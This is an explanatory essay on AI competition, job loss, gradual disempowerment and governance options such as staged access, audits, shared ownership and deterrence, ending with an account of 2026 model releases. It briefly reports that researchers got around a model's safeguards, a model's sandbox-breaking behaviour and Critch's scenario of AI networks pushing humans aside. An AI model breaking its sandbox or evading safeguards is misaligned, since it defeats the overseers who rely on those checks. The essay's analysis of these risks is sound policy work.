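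Yank-Jacobs makes a different case against Zuckerberg in November's *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*. When Meta was far behind, its relaxed attitude to oversight hardly mattered to other labs. Now it has a popular personal assistant and one of the most capable models, so a lab that takes its time may lose customers to Meta. In the model, going from four fully informed teams to five raises the risk only from 61 to 67 percent, but the effect on an agreement could be larger. If four labs take three extra months over safety and Meta doesn't, Meta gains three months on all of them, and they may decide that being careful would leave them too far behind.

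Yank-Jacobs contrasts this with Anthropic's "race to the top," in which one company's high safety standards force others to match them. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, safety can help a company compete instead of holding it back. But he admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds everyone up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed slowing down, and asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all. The leader would benefit from a slowdown, while a company that is catching up benefits from a fast race.

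Zuckerberg answers that the market already punishes companies whose products get out of control. This works for harm that customers notice, since few people would keep an agent that emptied their bank account. It works much less well for a catastrophe that mostly hurts other people. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a risk that could cost the world $20 trillion, its shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, a twentieth of the damage, but they keep all the profit if nothing goes wrong.

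ABC News quotes Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, who suggests judging AI companies as we judge airlines, by whether they avoid crashes. Airlines compete fiercely on price and are still very safe. But regulators require all of them to maintain their planes, so no airline can undercut the others by skipping inspections.

### Ten bakeries

In his thought experiment about business, Zuckerberg expects prosperity to be more widely shared if every company has superintelligence than if only one does. He is probably right about customers, but it is much less clear whether he is right about workers.

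Suppose a town has ten bakeries, each with an equally good AI. A loaf sells for $4, of which $1.50 pays the staff. One bakery replaces its staff with machines that cost 50 cents a loaf and cuts its price to $3. The others must do the same or lose their customers. Everyone in town gets cheaper bread, whereas a monopolist would probably have kept the extra dollar. But all the bakers lose their jobs. A monopolist who was fond of her staff could have kept them on, because no rival would have undercut her.

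Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, sees the same trap in working hours. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week by the end of the century. Productivity has since risen about eightfold, yet people work roughly twice as long as he expected. Dasdan argues that each firm gains by using better technology to produce more, whatever its rivals do, even though everyone might be happier if all firms shortened the working day. He thinks competition between AI developers has the same structure but is harder to fix.

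The history is more encouraging than the theory. Dasdan also cites research showing that yearly working hours in industrial countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 by 2000, mostly before the 1970s. Laws and unions helped shorten hours, so competition didn't prevent people from sharing the gains in leisure. But unions' power comes mainly from the ability to strike, which is useful only while employers need the work.

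### Will invention create jobs?

Zuckerberg thinks people's work will still be needed. Before the industrial revolution, he writes, 90 percent of people were farmers, and machines freed most of them to do other things. He expects new occupations such as designing custom toys, building virtual worlds and using superintelligence to devise personal medical treatments. He also says he can't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

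His best argument is that compute will always be finite. An employer will pay a person no more than it would cost to have an AI do the same job equally well:

Highest wage for a job = chip time the job needs × price of chip time

Suppose an AI needs an hour of chip time to do the bookkeeping a person does in a day. If chip time sells for $200 an hour because people are using AI to invent valuable things, a human bookkeeper can earn up to $200 a day, even if the AI is better at every task. Economists call this comparative advantage.

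Suppose AI becomes 100 times as efficient, so that the bookkeeping takes 36 seconds. If an hour of chip time also produces 100 times as many inventions, each as valuable as before, the price of that hour rises to $20,000 and the bookkeeper can still earn $200 a day. But if people make the most valuable inventions first, later ones will be worth less, and the price will rise less. If it rises only tenfold, the world will be much richer, but she can earn at most $20 a day.

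Zuckerberg says superintelligence can invent an unlimited number of valuable things. That may be true, but for his argument to work, their value must not fall much as their number grows, and people must keep directing the inventing. He expects small numbers of people to run large companies with the help of their agents, but it isn't obvious why agents that good would need any people.

Bostrom took the pessimistic side in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, he argued that in a multipolar world with cheap substitutes for human workers, wages would fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. Food might not get cheap enough to compensate, because data centers and farms compete for land and energy. He compared workers to horses, which carriages and plows made more useful for a long time before cars and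 tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s.

The farmers, unlike the horses, found other work because people could still do many things that machines couldn't. Superintelligence, by definition, leaves very few intellectual tasks that people do better, so people would have to compete on price or find customers who specifically want a human. Some customers would, just as people still watch humans play chess although computers have been better at it for decades. *Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought a doctor would become more of a friend and motivational coach, and that people who worked well with machines would grow rich and employ others as something like personal servants. People would still have work, but this falls short of Zuckerberg's promise that everyone will have more power to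 shape the future.

The early evidence on jobs is mixed. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI had fallen compared with less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held up. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours in Denmark. Both studies came before the much more capable agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what happens when AI can do nearly everything a worker does. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster (CMS, 2026). Workers could then have far less time to adjust than farmers' families, who had generations.

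### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that people would lose influence as well as wages. The economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people vote, shop and complain, and partly because they can't run without people. AI could remove that second reason without anyone planning it.

People influence companies as workers and as customers. A company that treats its engineers badly loses them to a competitor, and one that makes things nobody wants goes bankrupt. If AI does the work, workers can no longer influence companies by threatening to leave. If most income then goes to whoever owns the machines, companies will also focus less on what everyone else wants to buy.

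Culture has always needed people to create it and pass it on, which puts some limit on how harmful it can be. A religion that told all its followers to starve themselves would soon die out. AI systems can write songs, spread rumors and keep people company, and an idea that spreads through them can survive without doing its human audience any good. Personal agents might speed this up. If most people have an agent read the news for them, publishers will start writing for the agents.

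The state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what may happen when it can get its money and labor from AI instead. Kulveit and colleagues add that government, business and the press now help to correct one another. Voters can regulate a company, journalists can expose a minister, and a business can fund the opposition. If people lose influence over all three at once, they can no longer use one to correct another. For example, AI companies could fund both political campaigns and the news coverage of them.

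Competition between AIs could push people aside even if no AI disobeys. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described how this might happen in a 2021 essay, "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like." Companies hand more and more of their management to AI because it is faster and cheaper. They trade mostly with other automated companies, since human managers can't keep up. Critch calls the resulting network a production web. A mine might sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. Every company in the loop makes a profit, but the loop doesn't have to make anything that people use. In Critch's story, it keeps growing until it uses up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

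Nobody controls the production web, which makes it hard to stop. If one company decided to slow down for the sake of the local water supply, a competitor would fill its orders. Making each AI loyal to its company wouldn't help, because the AIs in the story are already loyal.

Anthony Aguirre thinks Meta's path is "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment" (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg wants the opposite, and the personal agents he plans are supposed to prevent this. But the companies in Critch's scenario could all have got their AI from a perfectly open market, so wide access to AI may not be enough.

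One objection is that shareholders, voters and customers would still be around to notice if things were clearly going wrong, and they could change course. People have often reformed industries that poisoned their rivers, which is a good reason to doubt the most extreme versions of the story. But noticing a problem isn't always enough to fix it. The 1,324 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" understood the race they were in better than almost anyone, and they still needed a government to help them slow down.

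### Living on capital

A more cheerful reply is that people could stop working and live very well on what they own. Bostrom expected capital to earn all the income in such an economy, and that income would be large. If the economy grew a thousandfold, someone with $10,000 in a fund that owned a part of everything would have $10 million, provided her share of the economy stayed the same.

Robin Hanson has long argued that people should rely on law and property rights more than on giving machines the right values. In a 2009 post, "Prefer Law to Values," he compared future robots to the people we live among now, whose values we don't fully share either. Machines that trade with one another would need property rights, and confiscating what humans owned would weaken those rights for everyone, so the machines might prefer to leave humans alone.

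This only helps people who own something, and the poorest half of the world's population owns about 2 percent of its wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal to address this in advance by having the government buy everyone a varied portfolio of shares at 18, with limits on selling it. People whose labor lost its value would then gain from rising dividends. The proposal would be much easier to pass while most voters still had jobs and their taxes still funded the government.

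The number of AIs could also be a problem. Bostrom pointed out that if every new person or AI received resources from a common pool, the population would tend to grow until there was barely enough for each. AIs can copy themselves in minutes, so even a generous basic income would soon shrink if it included them. He thought a society could avoid this by requiring whoever creates a new being to provide for it.

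Hanson's argument also assumes that the powerful can't break the rules for one group without breaking them for everybody, but they often have. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The winning side's lawyers included a former attorney general. The federal government forced the Cherokee out anyway in 1838, and thousands died, while property law still protected the settlers who took their land.

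### An agent for someone nobody needs

The Cherokee had the kind of lawyer Zuckerberg wants everyone to have, but they could not make the government obey the court.

A personal agent has the same limits. If an AI can do a translator's work for $3 an hour, her agent couldn't get her much more than that, even if it found every vacancy in the world, wrote perfect applications and negotiated brilliantly, because employers could use the AI instead. A billion agents could organize a general strike in an afternoon, but the strike would give workers no leverage if employers didn't need their labor.

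The agent would be more useful if she had something else to bargain with. If she owned shares, it could vote them and warn her about a bad merger. If she had money to spend, it could join a boycott for her. If officials still obeyed elected governments, it could explain a thousand-page bill to her before she voted. It might also persuade people to help her simply out of kindness, as we already help many people who can't give us anything in return, but anyone who wanted to ignore her would have an equally persuasive agent.

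She might even lose her own AI. If Meta's free version depends on advertising, it may not last, because advertisers won't pay much to reach someone with nothing to spend.

So the agents would do the most for people in the years before AI can replace them, when employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. People could use the agents then to win legal protections and a share of the capital that would be hard to take away later. A fast race would shorten those years.

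## What arrangements lie between one superintelligence and open access for all?

Slowing the race would give people more time to use their bargaining power, but somebody would still have to decide who gets each new model. One careful project and open access for everyone are the extremes, and most practical proposals fall between them. Some of these don't spread AI at all. The last column of the table shows whether each proposal would reduce the danger of a few people ruling, the danger of many people causing harm, or both.

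| Arrangement | What it spreads | What it restricts | Who enforces it | Danger it reduces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged access | A new ability, to vetted defenders first | Public access, for a time | The developer, sometimes a government | The many |
| Mandatory testing | Models that pass | Release of models that fail | Governments | The many |
| Delayed open weights | Weights, after a wait | Copies of the newest models | The developer, or a law | The many at first, the few a little later |
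| Common rules and audits | Development, among several labs | Unsafe training and release | Regulators and outside auditors | Both |
| Defensive acceleration | Protective technology | Very little | Nobody, since funders and builders choose to do it | Both |
| Resilience | The ability to withstand and repair harm | Very little | Many institutions, each in its own field | Mostly the many |
| Open Global Investment | Shares and votes in AI companies | Seizure of those companies by governments | Courts, shareholders and the host country | The few |
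| Deterrence | No technology | Any state's bid for sole control | Rival states | Mostly the few |

### Vetted defenders first

Under staged access, a developer gives a new model to people who can use it for protection, and keeps it from everyone else until those people have had time to act. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. Zuckerberg's plan to share unfinished models is similar, but only the government would get early access.

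One obvious worry is that a private company draws up the list. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A firm on the list can secure its products before its competitors can, and a lab could leave out a firm that had criticized it. But without a list, attackers would get the model on the same day as defenders. A public body could choose the firms instead, and Anthropic suggests that an independent organization might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. Even then, staged access would not reduce the danger from the few, and might add to it, because the insiders would have a tool that nobody else had.

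### Testing every capable model

In its July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Dario Amodei, who wrote the statement, welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He thought tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous, so an open model that passed could be released to everyone.

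But a government that can stop a release can also use that power against a company it dislikes. Anthropic had reason to worry, because the US government had cut off two of its models in June. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's answer that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

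The tests would also have to be global, or developers could release dangerous models from a country that didn't require them. Amodei thinks even China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, because that is in its interest too. Release tests would do much less about his greatest fear, that an authoritarian state will train a model in secret and give it only to its army and security service.

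### Open weights, but later

A developer could sell access to a model at first and publish the weights months or years later. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published a small version in February but held back the largest for fear of misuse. It released the largest version in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

The wait helps defenders only until somebody else publishes a similar model:

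Defenders' head start = the developer's delay or the time until a rival's open release, whichever is shorter

If a lab waits a year but a competitor publishes after five months, defenders get only five months. That is enough to fix a lot of software but far too little to prepare for an engineered disease. Tying the release to a condition, such as most hospitals having installed the necessary patches, might be better than tying it to a date.

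People would eventually get a model that no company could take away from them, but it would be an old one. If AI became 100 times as efficient in a year, year-old weights would offer little protection against the lab that had published them.

### Several labs under the same rules

Governments could also allow several developers but hold them all to common safety rules, checked by outside auditors. No lab would then have a monopoly, and none could get ahead by skipping precautions. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) supports independent audits, although its writers disagree about much else and some expect much faster progress than Kapoor does. September's White House pledge also includes audits, but it is voluntary.

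An auditor who depends on a company's permission is in a weak position. METR could study research at Anthropic only because Anthropic let it in, and METR had no power to order changes. Bank examiners have much more power, because the law lets them read a bank's confidential records and their agencies can make the bank change its practices. AI auditors could have similar powers.

Auditing each lab separately would miss harm that arises when different labs' agents interact. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands," since it is hard to say who is responsible when thousands of agents each play a small part. Partly for this reason, they want monitors for the whole agent market.

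### Defensive acceleration and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, starts with protection instead of access. In his 2023 essay "My Techno-Optimism," he proposed speeding up technologies that favor defense. He called this approach "d/acc," where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic, among other things. His examples include better indoor air, early detection of new diseases, secure software, and tools that help people check what they read.

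Buterin argued that good defenses also protect freedom, because people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful ruler to do it. The approach therefore addresses both dangers. An air filter removes a virus whether a terrorist or a government released it, and encryption keeps out both thieves and the secret police.

But a lot of technology isn't clearly defensive. A program that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as the company that makes it. Protective technology may also arrive too late if superintelligence is only a few years away. Buterin addressed this concern about timing in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that wasn't enough, building a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI machines would need weekly approval from several international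 bodies to keep running. The approval would cover every machine or none, so nobody could use it to shut down only a rival's machines.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on institutions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and banks are better placed to stop the fraud. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping those models away from bad people. They favor many kinds of defense and call resilience the most neglected.

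They don't want to protect institutions from all change, either. If AI can discover drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, they would ask how to make the trials faster instead of treating the delay as permanent. Faster trials would also help in a pandemic.

A skeptic could say that institutions change too slowly to keep up. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than people can safeguard it. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that human and organizational change also limits how fast AI transforms society, which leaves time to prepare. This seems right about hospitals and factories, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to reorganize. There is at least more money for the work now. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston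 (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

### Spreading ownership

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a plan in which people all over the world could own shares in the companies that build advanced AI, while governments regulated the technology. Individuals, pension funds and foreign states could all invest, perhaps with a cap of 20 percent for any one country. In Bostrom's illustration, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, but the others might be reserved for founders or for citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI. The plan works with one company or several, and Bostrom doesn't choose between them.

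A country that owned part of the leading company would lose less by coming second, so it would have less reason to race recklessly. Investors would need to trust the host government not to seize the company, so Bostrom suggests putting some data centers abroad. The machines could also be set to run only while enough countries kept sending coded approval.

Most people can't afford many shares, and the richest 1 percent own almost half the world's wealth. Bostrom replies that a national project would be even less equal. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the US government owned the AI and all Americans had an equal stake, 4.2 percent of humanity would have everything:

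Gini coefficient = 1 − 0.042 = about 0.96

This is a good answer to someone who wants to nationalize AI to make it fairer, but the difference is small, and owning shares doesn't guarantee control. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Meta, yet Zuckerberg effectively chooses its board. Bostrom would ideally spread votes as well as profits. Otherwise, a handful of people could still run a company with a billion owners. Misuse would still be left to government rules.

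### Threats between states

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who has since joined Meta, compares a country that seizes sole control of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues. The paper argues that rivals would sabotage such a country's project before it succeeded. They might begin by spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then openly attack data centers with hackers or, in the end, missiles. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to seize control. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also proposes keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, which addresses the danger of many people having advanced AI.

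Nuclear deterrence had the advantage that each side could count the other's missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two countries might each think they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to reduce such mistakes by making clear which projects would provoke an attack, allowing inspections and building data centers far from cities. That would help, but a government would still have to decide whether a secretive project was a bid for dominance or an ordinary commercial model. Deterrence between states also does nothing for citizens whose own government uses AI against them.

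### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a lab finishes a model that can find serious flaws in almost any program, and a small rural clinic runs software with three such flaws.

Under staged access, the software's makers would get the model first and could write patches, but the clinic would have to install them. Mandatory tests would show that the model was dangerous, but someone would still have to decide what to do about it. The regulator might allow a public version that refused to help with attacks. Delaying the open weights would give the clinic a few more months before anyone could run the model without those limits. Common rules would stop a competitor from releasing a similar model without safeguards a week later, and auditors could check that the lab wasn't using its own copy to break into other companies.

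Defensive acceleration might mean funding software that patches the clinic's computers automatically. Resilience would mean keeping backups and paper records so doctors could still treat patients after a break-in. The backups and paper records would help even if the attacker used a flaw nobody else had found.

Open Global Investment wouldn't fix any of the three flaws, although shareholders could press the lab to be careful. A tool for finding flaws is a long way from sole control of superintelligence, so deterrence probably wouldn't apply unless a rival state misread what the tool was. If the lab had an AI that was rapidly improving itself, both arrangements would matter far more and the clinic's backups would be little help.

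### How companies released such models in 2026

In practice, companies relied mostly on staged access. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a volunteer who handled ten reports one at a time would need almost five months, about as long as open models take to catch up in AISI's tests.

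On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It said hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, but no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about a week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with guardrails, and the stronger Mythos 5 to a restricted group.

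On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Two weeks later, officials let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. They lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a better filter.

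No government could have recalled open weights this way. But the order also took the model away from people using it to find and fix flaws, and it came without the kind of legal process Anthropic wanted.

OpenAI took similar steps. It had already given vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, and officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability and paused some internal work with it. According to Platformer, no AI company had publicly limited its internal use of a model before. The pause was a step toward addressing Zuckerberg's worry about labs that keep their best models to themselves.

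By November, Anthropic had settled on selling one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new Fable blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. The rural clinic can therefore use Fable today. If Fable refuses to run a test the clinic needs, the clinic can apply for fuller access, provided it has a security professional who qualifies.
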